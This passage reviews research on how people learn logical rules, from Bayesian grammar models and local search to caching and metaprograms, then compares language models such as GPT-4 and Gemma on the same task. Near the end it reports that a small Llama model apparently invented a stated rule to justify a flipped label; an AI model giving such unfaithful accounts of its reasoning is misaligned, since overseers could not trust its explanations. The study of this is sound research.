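The fits so far describe averages over many people. Piantadosi and colleagues also plotted each person's answers in the wudsy experiment for six of the rules, with one row per participant and one column per object. Many of the rows show a sudden jump from frequent mistakes to perfect or almost perfect answers. On one rule of medium difficulty, three people found the rule early and then made no mistakes for most of the experiment, while others kept making the same mistakes about the same objects.

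Averaging across people hides these jumps. Suppose 20 people are each right 60% of the time until they find the rule and 98% of the time afterwards, and a different person finds it in each of the first 20 sets. Average accuracy then rises steadily from 60% to 98%, by about two points per set, even though each person improves in a single jump.

People who see the same list of examples jump at different times, so the evidence alone doesn't set the timing. A decisive example could still contribute to a jump by suddenly making one rule much more probable than the others. The jumps also suggest that people keep a rule from one set to the next. Someone who drew a new rule from the posterior for every set would switch between right and wrong rules while the posterior was divided, and would make gradually fewer mistakes.

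People's own descriptions would be the most direct evidence of which rule each person had in mind, but many descriptions in the wudsy experiment were ambiguous, so the researchers did not analyse them. Individual answers are also ambiguous early in a list, when many rules still give the same answer for most of the objects. A model of how a person moves from one rule to the next therefore helps in inferring which rule they had in mind.

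### Keeping a rule until it fails

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) studied a simple procedure of this kind called win-stay, lose-sample. The learner holds one rule at a time. In one version, after each new label, the learner keeps the current rule with a probability equal to the one the rule assigned to that label. Otherwise, they draw a new rule from the updated posterior.

Suppose that 60% of a large group have the rule "circle" and 40% have "blue", and that these shares match the posterior. A green circle then turns out to be wudsy. With the noise from the earlier worked example, this label has a probability of 0.95 under "circle" and 0.05 under "blue", so 57% of the group keep "circle" and 2% keep "blue". The new posterior probabilities are in the same ratio, 57 to 2. The remaining 41% draw a rule from the new posterior, so they also divide in that ratio. The group ends up with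 97% on "circle" and 3% on "blue", as Bayes' rule prescribes.

The group's answers thus match exact Bayesian inference after every example, although each person has only one rule and usually keeps it. But the procedure doesn't explain its hardest step, drawing a new rule from the posterior, which requires finding good rules among infinitely many. The remaining studies are about how people might do that.

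### Building a rule from an example

In the grammars described so far, the learner draws a new rule at random, without using the examples, and then checks it against them. This wastes a lot of effort. Bramley, Rothe and colleagues report in *Grounding Compositional Hypothesis Generation in Specific Instances* (2018) that about 20% of the rules from their grammar were true of everything, such as "all cones are red or not red", and another 15% were self-contradictory. They propose that people instead start from an object they have seen and build a rule that is true of it.

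Their task was based on the game Zendo, in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of pieces. The pieces were triangular "cones" in three sizes and three colours, which could also point in different directions, touch or lie on top of one another. Suppose that a scene with a large red cone, a medium green cone and a small green cone follows the rule. The proposed procedure has four steps:

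1. Pick a cone and one of its features, such as the medium cone and its size.
2. Turn this into a statement, such as "is medium" or "is at least medium". The second is an option because it also covers the large cone.
3. With probability 1/2, extend the statement with "and" or "or". Otherwise leave it as it is.
4. Count the cones that fit and add a quantifier that makes the whole rule true of the scene. Two cones are at least medium, so the rule could be "some cone is at least medium" or "exactly two cones are at least medium".

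Thirty people each tried to learn ten rules, ranging from "there's a red" to "some pieces are stacked". For each rule, they saw one scene that followed it, built seven more scenes to test, and then predicted which of eight new scenes would follow it. They were right 66% of the time. The researchers compared three models of these predictions. The table gives each model's BIC, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for adjustable parameters. A lower BIC is better.

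| Model | BIC | People it fits best | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 3,327 | 17 | 50% |
| rules drawn from the grammar | 3,195 | 3 | 72% |
| rules built from an example | 3,085 | 10 | 70% |

A model that builds rules from examples describes the group better than one that draws them from the grammar, although it is slightly less accurate at the task. The evidence is weak, however, because random guessing fits 17 of the 30 people best, and the model that builds rules from examples gives people's answers a geometric mean probability of only about 53%, compared with 51% for the model that draws from the grammar.

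Starting from an example should help most when a learner can consider only a few rules, because more of those rules will fit the other examples. When the researchers limited both models to 1, 10 or 100 initial rules, the example-based model made more accurate predictions. However, people's accuracy was closest to that of the models with 1,000 initial rules. The whole task took about 34 minutes on average, or less than three and a half minutes per problem, so a person would have had to average about five rules a second to consider 1,000.

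If people do start from examples, they don't have the kind of fixed prior that the fits to the wudsy data assume. A scene with three blue cones suggests the rule "exactly three are blue", but a scene with one blue cone doesn't. An operation could then appear often in people's guesses just because the examples suggested it, and an analyst who assumed a fixed grammar would conclude that people find the operation natural.

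### Editing the current guess

A learner whose rule has failed can revise it instead of starting again. In *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference*, Fränken, Theodoropoulos and Bramley (2022) asked participants to run small experiments in a simulated environment, predict the results of new cases and state their best guess about the hidden rule. They then gathered more evidence or saw evidence that someone else had gathered, and revised their guesses. The revised guesses took account of the new evidence but kept peculiar elements of the first guesses.

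Fränken and colleagues propose that people search briefly, starting from their current guess. They tested two ways of changing that guess. One, the regrowing step of the Metropolis-Hastings search, deletes part of the rule and fills the gap from the grammar. The other, which they call tree surgery, replaces, adds or removes a single element and leaves the rest unchanged.

In the toy grammar, to change "circle or blue" to "circle and blue" in one step, regrowing has to pick the topmost of the rule's five nonterminals (probability 1/5) and then generate "circle and blue" from nothing (probability 1/576). The probability of the whole step is 1 in 2,880. A simple form of surgery, which picks one of the three words at random and replaces it with another of the same kind, makes the same change with probability 1/3, because "and" is the only possible replacement for "or".

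*Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a review of this research, reports that participants often made changes of this kind, altering an operation near the top of a rule while keeping the parts below it. Their guesses also depended more on their previous ones than regrowing predicts. Short searches with tree surgery described the revisions better than regrowing did, and Fränken and colleagues found that they also did better than an idealised Bayesian learner and win-stay, lose-sample. Win-stay, lose-sample also predicts that people keep their rules, but when it drops a rule, the replacement has no special connection to the old one, whereas people's new guesses resembled their old ones.

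### Why the order of examples matters

A learner who edits the current guess can reach different conclusions from the same examples, depending on their order. Suppose the only possible rules are the six single features of the toy grammar (three shapes and three colours), and a blue circle, a green circle and a blue triangle are all wudsy. "Circle" and "blue" each get two of the three right. If labels are as noisy as in the earlier worked example, an exact Bayesian learner gives each of these two rules a probability of 47%, whatever order the examples come in.

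One learner settles on "circle" after seeing the blue circle and the green circle, and then sees the blue triangle. The learner tries replacing "circle" with one of the other five features, chosen at random, and accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The replacement is "blue" with probability 1/5, and the learner accepts it because it fits as well as "circle". The other four replacements fit worse, so the learner nearly always rejects them. If the blue triangle comes before the green circle, the learner settles on "blue" first and the same calculation applies in reverse. The table shows the probability that the learner ends up with "circle".

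| Attempts to change the rule | Blue triangle last | Green circle last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 20% |
| 5 | 51% | 44% |
| 10 | 48% | 47% |
| exact Bayesian inference | 47% | 47% |

The order effect nearly disappears after ten attempts because there are only six rules. It would last much longer in a realistic grammar, where most changes make a rule worse and good rules can be many edits apart.

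Memory decay in the wudsy model also makes order matter, but in the opposite direction. When the blue triangle comes last, decay favours "blue", the rule that fits the latest object, whereas a short search favours "circle", the rule the learner already had. The wudsy fits include decay but cannot represent attachment to an earlier guess, so if some participants were stuck on their first idea, their answers may have been counted as noise.

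### Children's guesses

If adults search close to their current ideas, children might search more widely. *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (Bramley and Xu, 2023) compared 54 children, averaging almost nine years old, with 50 adults on a task in which they ran tests to guess a series of hidden causal rules. The children built more elaborate tests and made substantially more complex guesses. Their ideas were more varied, but they found simple explanations less reliably.

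Bramley and Xu suggest that children produce more elaborate rules than adults because their mechanisms for constructing rules are less finely tuned. In a grammar, children might choose expansions more evenly, so they add another connective where an adult would usually stop. But the children also saw different evidence, because participants designed their own tests. If people build rules from the scenes they see, elaborate scenes will suggest elaborate rules even to someone with an adult's grammar. Showing children and adults the same scenes would help separate the two explanations.

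Children can make complex guesses without responding at random. *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data* (2026) used a language-of-thought model to infer which mental program likely produced each child's response to a pattern. Among children from two cultures, rules that combine simpler operations explained individual responses better than simple heuristics did.

### Reusing parts of earlier rules

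In the models so far, a learner who gives up a rule keeps nothing from it, so they would have to rediscover any useful combination of operations for the next problem. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024) propose that people instead cache these combinations, storing each one in the library so they can reuse it as a single unit.

One of their tasks involved "magic eggs" that changed the length of a stick. The eggs had different numbers of stripes and spots, and a stick consisted of a number of segments. The rule was

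new length = (old length × stripes) − spots

In three of the six examples, the egg had no spots, so it was fairly easy to see that the number of stripes multiplied the length. In the other three, the egg had both stripes and spots. One group saw the easy examples first and made a guess, then saw the hard ones and guessed again. Another group saw the hard examples first.

By the end, both groups had seen the same six examples. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues report that almost half of the people who started with the easy ones found the correct rule, while nobody in the other group described it exactly. On new combinations of eggs and sticks, the first group was 45% accurate and the second was 22% accurate, which is close to chance. The second group tended to give complicated rules that didn't fit well. Several people wrote that spots remove segments and stripes add them, except that nothing changes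 when there is just one stripe. This rule explains four of the six examples.

An exact Bayesian learner with a fixed library would have reached the same conclusion whether it saw the easy or the hard examples first. In the caching model, people who start with the easy examples store "old length × stripes" and then only need to subtract the spots. Starting with the hard examples leads them to store something less useful, which makes the correct rule harder to find later.

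Caching can change a rule's probability a great deal. In the toy grammar, "(circle or square) and blue" has a prior probability of 1 in 27,648. Suppose that a learner has cached "circle or square" and that it is now a seventh option for FEATURE, as probable as each of the other six. The same rule then has a probability of

1/4 × (1/2 × 1/7)² = 1/784

and is about 35 times as probable as before.

Across four experiments, Zhao and colleagues found strong effects of the order of examples. Their caching models described people's behaviour much better than the alternatives they tested, including a standard model with a fixed set of primitives. A good first guess would also help a learner who only edits the current rule and caches nothing, but a cached part should also help with later problems that have a different solution. In the practice effect that Tano and colleagues found, for example, people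 who had learned rules with xor were faster at a later rule that combined xor with "and". Their model explains this by raising the probability of xor itself, whereas caching can store any combination of operations.

If people cache combinations of primitives, two participants in the same experiment can have different libraries because they have had different ideas. Learning several wudsy rules in a row would add to these differences, which the fits don't account for.

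### Programs that edit programs

Caching makes a useful part easier to reuse, but a learner still has to find it first. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) studies how people might find complex rules with very little searching. The researchers tested 389 people on 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. On each trial, a participant saw a list, typed in the list they thought the rule would produce and then saw the correct answer. One of the easier rules turns 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7.

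This task gives better evidence about individuals than yes-or-no questions do, because a random guess is right only about once in 10³⁰ trials. Rule and colleagues counted a rule as acquired once a person made no more mistakes. At least half of the participants acquired 54 of the 100 rules within eight trials.

The rules in their model are small computer programs, and its library includes operations that edit programs as well as operations on numbers and lists. A metaprogram is a program that contains such editing operations. For the doubling rule, which we can call F, the search can find a metaprogram that works as follows:

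1. Memorise the example, that F turns 1, 3, 9, 7 into 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7.
2. Split it into smaller steps. F turns a list that starts with 1 into 1, 1, followed by the result of applying F to the rest. It turns a list that starts with 3 into 3, 3, followed by the result of applying F to the rest, and so on.
3. Compare these steps, keep what they have in common and put a variable where they differ. F turns a list that starts with x into x, x, followed by the result of applying F to the rest.

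A search that changes programs at random has to discover this pattern by chance, while the editing operations take it directly from the example.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, both this model and Fleet, which searches in a similar way but without the editing operations, matched people's performance. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while the model with editing operations kept at least 84% of its rate of acquisition. The number of steps matters because people have little time to search, with three-quarters of their responses taking less than 30 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that a slow response leaves time for 3,000 to 6,000 steps if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, but only 30 to 60 if each takes half a second to a second. With 20 or 50 steps, the model with editing operations learned more slowly than with 5,000 but still performed within the human range.

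The benchmark favours the model, because the researchers mostly chose rules for which its editing operations are useful. The model can fail badly on rules where they aren't. It never made a correct prediction for 12 of the rules, including reversing a list and adding up its numbers, although people averaged well above 50% accuracy on these two. The comparison also relies on how quickly and accurately people learned, so it doesn't show that they used these particular edits.

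If the model is right, the difficulty of learning a rule is less direct evidence about primitives than it is taken to be in the library comparisons. The model's prior penalises both long programs and long metaprograms, and the model described people's behaviour much worse when either penalty was missing. A rule that is long when written in the basic operations can therefore still be easy to learn if a few edits produce it.

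### Is a short search still Bayesian?

A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that these models approximate Bayesian inference with limited effort. A Metropolis-Hastings search would eventually visit every rule in proportion to its posterior probability, but people have other things to do, so they stop after a few steps. In the example with "circle" and "blue", the order effect is an error that remains after one step and disappears after ten.

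This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If researchers can choose the number of steps and the kinds of edits to suit the data, they can call almost any pattern of guesses an approximation of Bayesian inference. The claim is easier to test if they set the number of steps independently, as Rule and colleagues tried to do with response times.

The theory also predicts that order effects should shrink with each additional step, so it would count against the theory if people with more time and a good reason to use it stayed just as attached to their first guess. It also predicts how readily people switch between two rules. Suppose that "circle" is three times as probable as "blue", and that each is equally likely to come to mind as a replacement for the other. Someone who has "blue" should then be three times as likely to switch to "circle" as someone who has "circle"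 is to switch to "blue". If people never switched to the less probable rule, they would settle on the nearest good rule, and more time wouldn't bring them closer to the posterior.

Caching is harder to defend as an approximation to exact Bayesian inference, which uses each piece of evidence once. People who saw the easy eggs first used those examples to decide what to cache and then again to judge rules for all six, so the examples affected both the prior and the likelihood. More thinking time wouldn't remove this effect, because the learner would approach the posterior for a library that the same examples had already changed. Caching may still be a good strategy over a lifetime, since parts that were useful once are often useful again.

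### Where primitives come from

Caching also raises the question of where an adult's primitives came from. Adults' answers can't settle this, because someone who was born with xor and someone who cached it during the previous problem can both use "red xor square" as a short rule. Piantadosi and colleagues write that it is natural to think of primitives as innate, but that adults may also have operations they defined earlier in life using the innate ones.

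Jerry Fodor argued that if people learn concepts by testing hypotheses, they can only learn what their mental language can already express. Such learning can't expand what they are able to think, so the basic concepts must be innate. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, agree that earlier computational models do not answer this objection, because they start with all the primitives needed to express what they will eventually learn. The Bayesian rule model is a clear example, since it can't find a rule that its grammar doesn't generate.

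A learner can define xor using "and", "or" and "not", so the objection doesn't imply that xor is innate. The objection is stronger for quantifiers, because no single combination of Boolean connectives can state "another object is blue" for sets of every size. A learner with only those connectives therefore couldn't build "there exists" by combining them.

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's conclusion. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that some concepts are innate, as well as sensory representations, but that children later develop more powerful systems of concepts. Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, and the standard example is counting. Young children first memorise "one, two, three, four, five" as a list without knowing what most of the words mean. They learn what the first few mean using an innate ability to track up to three or four objects.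 They then notice that each step along the list goes with adding one object, and extend this pattern to the rest of the words. The new system can represent exactly seven, which neither the innate system for small sets nor a second innate system for approximate quantities can do.

In *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, De Benedetto and Poth (2024) reply to critics who have called this account imprecise and circular. One way to put the charge of circularity is that a child must already be able to think "one more than the last" to notice the pattern, but the process was supposed to produce that idea.

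Piantadosi accepts part of Fodor's argument but suggests that much less needs to be innate. According to Bramley, Zhao and colleagues, he points out that a logic with just two basic terms can express any computation, and that neurons could easily carry out the operations these terms describe. People could then start with a tiny innate stock of concepts and build everything else from it, including the logical connectives. Piantadosi's model of how children learn to count takes the same approach. Recursion, the ability of a procedure to call itself, is available from the start but has a low prior probability. In the model, children suddenly understand all the number words they can recite once they have enough evidence to overcome this low prior.

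Das and colleagues raise two objections to Piantadosi's model. First, a small change to the prior would make the leap happen when children know only "one" and "two", but researchers have not observed this in any culture. Second, extra practice at counting small sets helps children who know the first three number words make the leap. In Piantadosi's model it shouldn't, because these children already give the right answers for small sets. In Das and colleagues' own model, the practice helps children notice that the next word goes with one more object, and they then invent a new kind of number symbol. But their program chooses from 75 possible systems of number concepts, which include the stages that children go through. A follower of Fodor could object that the researchers have again built in the system that the child is supposed to invent.

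Studies of how people's libraries of logical primitives change over time would be more informative than more data from adults tested once. If people cache xor (exclusive or), those who have often needed it should learn new xor rules more easily than those who have not, and this advantage might fade without practice. If xor is an innate primitive, even young children without this practice should be able to use it as a single unit, although they might rarely think of it.

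## Language models given the same task

Piantadosi and colleagues ended their paper on the wudsy experiment by challenging other schools of cognitive science, including researchers who model the mind with neural networks, either to beat the Bayesian rule model's score on held-out human answers or to explain how a network could do this kind of learning. They expected networks to struggle because many of the rules are about relations between objects, the sets vary in size, and people learn from few examples and can change their minds after a single one.

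Two responses use large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Ellis used one to suggest rules for a Bayesian learner to weigh. Loo and colleagues had language models do the whole task without a Bayesian learner. Both report their main results as R², but the challenge specified log-likelihood, which Lake and colleagues use for networks that start from the Bayesian model.

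### Rules proposed in English

Ellis's model from 2023 keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the grammar with English. For each new set of objects, it goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reads the labelled sets so far and suggests up to 100 possible rules in English.
2. A second language model translates each rule into a short computer program that can label any object.
3. Bayes' rule weighs all the rules suggested so far, using a likelihood with noise and memory decay like the one in the wudsy model.
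4. The model predicts the labels of the new objects by averaging over the weighted rules.

The prior depends on the content of the English sentence. A small network turns each rule h into 384 numbers, φ₁(h) to φ₃₈₄(h), and the prior is

P(h) ∝ exp(θ₁φ₁(h) + … + θ₃₈₄φ₃₈₄(h))

Ellis fitted the weights θ to people's answers on one list of examples per rule and tested the model on the other list. Over the first 15 of the 25 sets, the model explained 81% of the variation in people's answers. Fitting the prior to people was critical, because a prior that used the probability of the English sentence depended too much on how a rule was worded.

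The model fitted people somewhat better than a Bayesian rule model with a library of 28 logical primitives. It also needed far less searching, considering at most 1,500 suggestions per list, while the search with the logical library took about five billion steps in total.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. Ellis's model has about 400 adjustable parameters, compared with one for each of the 28 logical primitives. The format of GPT-4's prompt also revealed which kind of rule to look for, because it presented the examples for Boolean rules as a truth table and those for quantified rules as a plain list of sets. One of the three sample rules in the prompt that Ellis prints, "there is another object with the same color", is also a rule from the experiment. The logical library benefited from a pool of candidate rules that included some the search had found using later sets. Given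 these differences, a small gap in fit doesn't show that English is a better model of people's mental language than logic is.

Ellis's stronger argument concerns rules that nobody had planned for. Sixteen new participants, mostly from Ellis's department, quickly learned that "wudsy" meant either "has the majority colour" or "has the least common colour". The model, with its prior still fitted to the old data, predicted that people would learn the majority rule after two sets, which they did. It predicted four sets for the other rule, and people needed three.

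The 28 primitives cannot express either rule. A library with quantifiers and the relation "same object" could express them for sets of up to five objects, but only with a very long formula that counts the objects of each colour. Adding a primitive for "most" would solve the problem, but researchers would have to keep adding primitives as they thought of new rules to test.

English avoids this problem because it already has words for all these operations, but this also means the model can't show which of them are primitives. Its prior assigns weights to features of whole sentences, so "or" and "exists" don't have separate probabilities. Ellis treats English as a rough substitute for the language of thought and doesn't claim that people think in English.

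### Revising suggestions as examples arrive

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) developed the approach further in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*. Each hypothesis now has an English description and a matching program. The model keeps a limited pool of hypotheses, and after each example GPT-4 suggests revisions based on the current pool. The model then weighs the hypotheses, drops the poor ones and duplicates the good ones.

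Because the model revises earlier ideas, it can reproduce the effects of example order. In a version of the number game, people who saw 30, 31 and 33 first tended to settle on "numbers around 30", even when the later examples were 24, 21, 36 and 39. People who saw 31 near the end settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31. The model shows the same pattern. Giving people a memory task at the same time made them more attached to their first idea, and cutting the model's pool of hypotheses from 70 to 20 reproduced this effect.

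They did not test the model on the wudsy data, but they did test it on the Zendo data from Bramley, Rothe and colleagues, where it predicted people's answers better than the Bayesian model designed for that experiment. The fit improved as the model considered more hypotheses, up to a point, then got worse. On the list rules that Rule and colleagues studied, five suggestions per example were enough to predict which rules people find hard, and the predictions were far better than those from Rule and colleagues' own metaprogram search with 500,000 steps.

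Language models used on their own did not match people in these tests. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that this is because their training rewards solving problems but not tracking uncertainty. They leave open whether future models could learn to do both. But these tests used GPT-4 without further training on human answers, and Loo and colleagues found that such training makes a large difference.

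### Labelling objects from text

Loo and colleagues (*Journal of Memory and Language*, 2026) turned the wudsy experiment into text. A language model reads descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" (the text version calls squares rectangles), along with the correct labels so far, and labels the next objects "True" or "False". They tested ten models on the held-out list for each of the 112 rules. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models over the last quarter of each list.

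| Learner | All rules | Boolean rules | Quantified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 84.0% | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5% | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| people | 83.5% | 93.2% | 79.2% |

Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google, did about as well as people. But it had an advantage, because it learned the correct label of each object before labelling the next one, while people got no feedback until they had finished the whole set. If every object is wudsy whenever the set contains a triangle, for instance, the first label reveals all the others. GPT-4 labelled whole sets, as people did, so the difference in feedback may partly explain why Gemma did better than GPT-4 on quantified rules.

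Ellis reported that GPT-4 was well below human accuracy on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that differences in the prompts or updates to GPT-4 explain why their results differ from Ellis's. When they repeated their own test 11 months later using the same version name, GPT-4's accuracy on quantified rules had fallen from 73.7% to 69.3%, probably because OpenAI had changed the model.

### The rules that GPT-4 states

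High accuracy doesn't show which rule a learner is using, so Loo and colleagues also had GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each set. They compared its statements with the most probable rule in a refitted version of Piantadosi and colleagues' model with quantifiers. A rule counted as correct if it matched every label in the list.

By the end of the lists, GPT-4 had stated a correct rule for 15 of the 34 Boolean rules (44.1%), and the Bayesian model had found one for 28 (82.4%). For the quantified rules, GPT-4 never succeeded, while the Bayesian model did so for 22.7%. None of GPT-4's final rules contained a quantifier. Most of them were lists of features, as in these examples:

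| True rule | GPT-4's final rule | Labels right | Bayesian model's rule | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not circle | triangle or rectangle | 100% | not circle | 100% |
| blue or small | small triangle or small rectangle | 70% | blue or small | 100% |
| circle and blue | large and blue | 85% | larger than itself | 91% |
| circle xor blue | large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% | circle iff (yellow or green) | 100% |
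| one of the smallest | large, or medium triangle, or small rectangle or triangle | 35% | not larger than any object in the set | 100% |

The Bayesian model also makes some strange choices. In the third row, its most probable rule requires a wudsy object to be larger than itself, so no object can be wudsy.

Loo and colleagues suggest that people may be more like GPT-4 than like the Bayesian model. People might keep adding features to a rule to fit new examples instead of preferring short rules, and they might replace quantified rules with long Boolean ones. Labels alone often can't rule this out, because a list such as "triangle or rectangle" can be equivalent to a shorter rule.

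But other results from the wudsy experiment count against the suggestion. The Bayesian model predicted people's answers much less accurately without a preference for short rules. "One of the smallest" was among the easiest rules for people, whereas GPT-4's final rule got only 35% of the labels right. At least for this rule, people can't have been using a list like GPT-4's. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that some quantified rules may come more naturally to people than to language models.

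*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a different task. More than 1,700 people had attempted puzzles in which they worked out how one coloured grid turns into another. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model edit a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. This worked for about half of the errors. On one set of puzzles, these programs were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the researchers used the same procedure to reproduce correct answers. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems step by step, also tended to oversimplify.

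If people oversimplify in the wudsy experiment too, they are unlikely to build long lists. However, the editing procedure cannot lengthen a program, so it could not have found long lists even if people had used them. Fewer than a quarter of the errors it reproduced correspond to a program that gets even one of the puzzle's worked examples right, so some of these programs may not be rules that anyone believed.

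A language model that produces long statements may still find long rules hard to learn. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave four language models 20 examples of an invented word for quantities, such as whether Alice has "bnik" of the apples. In their grammar, "between 5 and 10" is written as "more than 5" and "less than 10", which takes three operations. As the number of operations rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for one Gemma model and from 90% to 74% for the largest model. The correlations between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96, though each is based on only five averages and one was not statistically significant. So language models can be biased towards simple rules without being given a prior over formulas. Wang and colleagues did not compare the models' learning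 curves with people's.

### Tuning a model on people's answers

The Bayesian rule models had parameters fitted to human answers, so Loo and colleagues gave Gemma-7B the same opportunity. They used the lists that Piantadosi and colleagues had used for fitting and adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters to reduce

−Σ [ r × log q + (1 − r) × log(1 − q) ]

where r is the share of people who called an object wudsy and q is the probability that Gemma gives to "True". The sum runs over the objects. This is almost the same as maximising the log-likelihood of people's answers, except that every object counts equally regardless of how many people labelled it.

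On the held-out lists, the tuned Gemma explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to all 112 rules. Piantadosi and colleagues had reported 66% for their best library with quantifiers, and Loo and colleagues found that Gemma also did significantly better than their own refitted version of that model. When they instead tuned Gemma on the correct labels, it became 92.7% accurate but explained only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules well is not enough to produce the close fit to people.

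The tuned Gemma reproduces many of the dips in people's learning curves, often with about the right depth. When it learns a rule, it usually does so at a similar pace to people, whereas the Bayesian model learns some rules that most people never do. But Gemma stayed near chance on "same colour as another object", a rule that both people and the Bayesian model learned. This failure is important because the rule is one of the few in the experiment that clearly require a quantifier. The failure can go unnoticed when the overall R² is high.

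The held-out lists use the same rules as the tuning lists, so Gemma might have learned something specific to each rule, such as how difficult people find it. Loo and colleagues therefore tuned another copy on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. Its fit to people on those 20 did not differ significantly from that of the copy tuned on all 112, and was much better than the untuned model's.

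This is good evidence that the tuning taught Gemma something general, but the 20 rules were not entirely new. Loo and colleagues point out that Gemma might handle "circle xor (not blue)" because it had seen the equivalent rule "not (circle xor blue)". A fairer test would leave all the rules that use a particular operation out of the tuning.

Ellis's two colour rules come closer to such a test, since none of the 112 rules involves a majority or minority. On the colour rules, the tuned Gemma behaved almost exactly like the untuned one. Further tuning on the minority rule raised its R² on the majority rule only from 0 to 0.22. Loo and colleagues conclude that tuning carries over to new rules only if they share logical components with the old ones. They think tuning probably makes Gemma use its existing concepts in a more human way rather than adding new ones.

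### A rival theory or an implementation?

Loo and colleagues argue that language models may offer a new theory of how people think about logic. The models could instead be implementing the Bayesian theory, with the network carrying out the same inference over the same primitives. Loo and colleagues consider this unlikely, because an implementation of the Bayesian model should not both fit people better than that model does and produce different kinds of rules.

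But in their study, GPT-4 stated the unusual rules, and a different model, the tuned Gemma, matched people's answers. Gemma was never asked for its rules, and when Loo and colleagues later measured GPT-4's fit to people, its R² was only 0.484, about the same as the untuned Gemma's. GPT-4's long lists therefore aren't evidence about how the tuned Gemma works or why it resembles people.

A network could fit people's responses better than the Bayesian model and still be an implementation of it. It could use exactly the same primitives and prior, but also have learned that people tend to overlook certain objects or stop paying attention after a long run of mistakes. It would then predict people's responses better than the original model without any new ideas about logic. Piantadosi and colleagues described all such lapses with a few parameters for noise and memory, which leaves plenty of room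 for improvement.

Loo and colleagues accept much of this. They call their evidence "inconclusive" on whether the difference lies in the primitives, the inference or both. They also note that when GPT-4 writes "or", we can't tell whether the word means the Boolean "or" or something slightly different. They claim only that something about the language model captures human thinking in a way that the Bayesian model doesn't. The results support this weaker claim, which leaves open whether people's logical primitives differ from those in the Bayesian model.

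Another concern is flexibility, since two percent of Gemma's parameters is well over 100 million, while the best Boolean grammar has 27 free parameters. The tuning data consist of only about 8,400 shares of "yes" answers (112 lists of about 75 objects). Testing on new lists and new rules guards against simple memorisation, as does the comparison with the model tuned on correct labels. But neither test shows whether the extra parameters capture people's logic or their lapses.

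*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), an unfinished paper from Brown University, examines cases where a model had agreed with people on five objects in a row and checks whether it also agreed on the sixth. The tuned Gemma did better than the Bayesian model, but a tuned version of GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model, did worse. So access to human answers isn't enough, and something about Gemma itself also matters. The researchers suspect, though, that tuning improves the fit without making the model's primitives more human-like, since a small amount of training on this task is unlikely to change how a model represents logic.

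Loo and colleagues emphasise that nobody built logical primitives into Gemma, and that it was trained only to predict words. If it has such primitives, it must have learned them, which would be relevant to Fodor's argument that basic concepts are innate. But its training text was written by people who already understood words like "and", "not", "same" and "only", and is full of those words. The result would show that a network can learn logical concepts from people who have them, but not that a child could acquire them without starting with any.

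Feiman, one of the study's authors, acknowledges in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that it is also difficult to know whether a model's training text included a similar task. The paper argues that these objects and labels are unlikely to resemble ordinary text. Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who was not involved in the study, argues more broadly in the same article that training a model to predict human language rewards it for imitating people, so its human-like behaviour might come from shared principles or from imitation.

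### Newer models and what happens inside them

Loo and colleagues left newer models to future research. The Brown paper tested two of them, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and found that both were better than GPT-4 at stating rules. But without tuning, no model's answers correlated highly with people's. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their trouble with quantifiers is weak evidence about what current models can learn. Still, a more capable model isn't necessarily a better model of people, as the version of Gemma tuned on correct labels shows.

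Examining a language model's internal activity is a more direct way to find out whether it uses logical operations. Loo and colleagues took a first step by checking whether GPT-4's labels agreed with the rules it stated. The labels and rules agreed for 96.3% of the objects in the Boolean lists, and the researchers concluded that both probably come from a common representation. But GPT-4 wrote its rule first, so it could have read the rule and applied it. Its accuracy on Boolean rules also fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state a rule, which suggests that it may work differently when it isn't asked for one.

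The Brown researchers intervened inside a small Llama model to test whether a single representation of the rule produced both the label and the stated rule. They ran the model once normally and once with altered examples that made it give the wrong label, and copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other. With a single representation, copying some parts should have changed both the label and the stated rule. For the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", copying some parts flipped the label but never changed the stated rule as well.

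In another test, the researchers flipped the model's latest label, for example from "False" to "True", before it stated its rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time, so the model seems to have made up a rule to justify its label. This doesn't settle the question for GPT-4, because the small Llama was poor at labelling objects while also stating rules. The results are also preliminary, and the copying experiment covered each rule only once.

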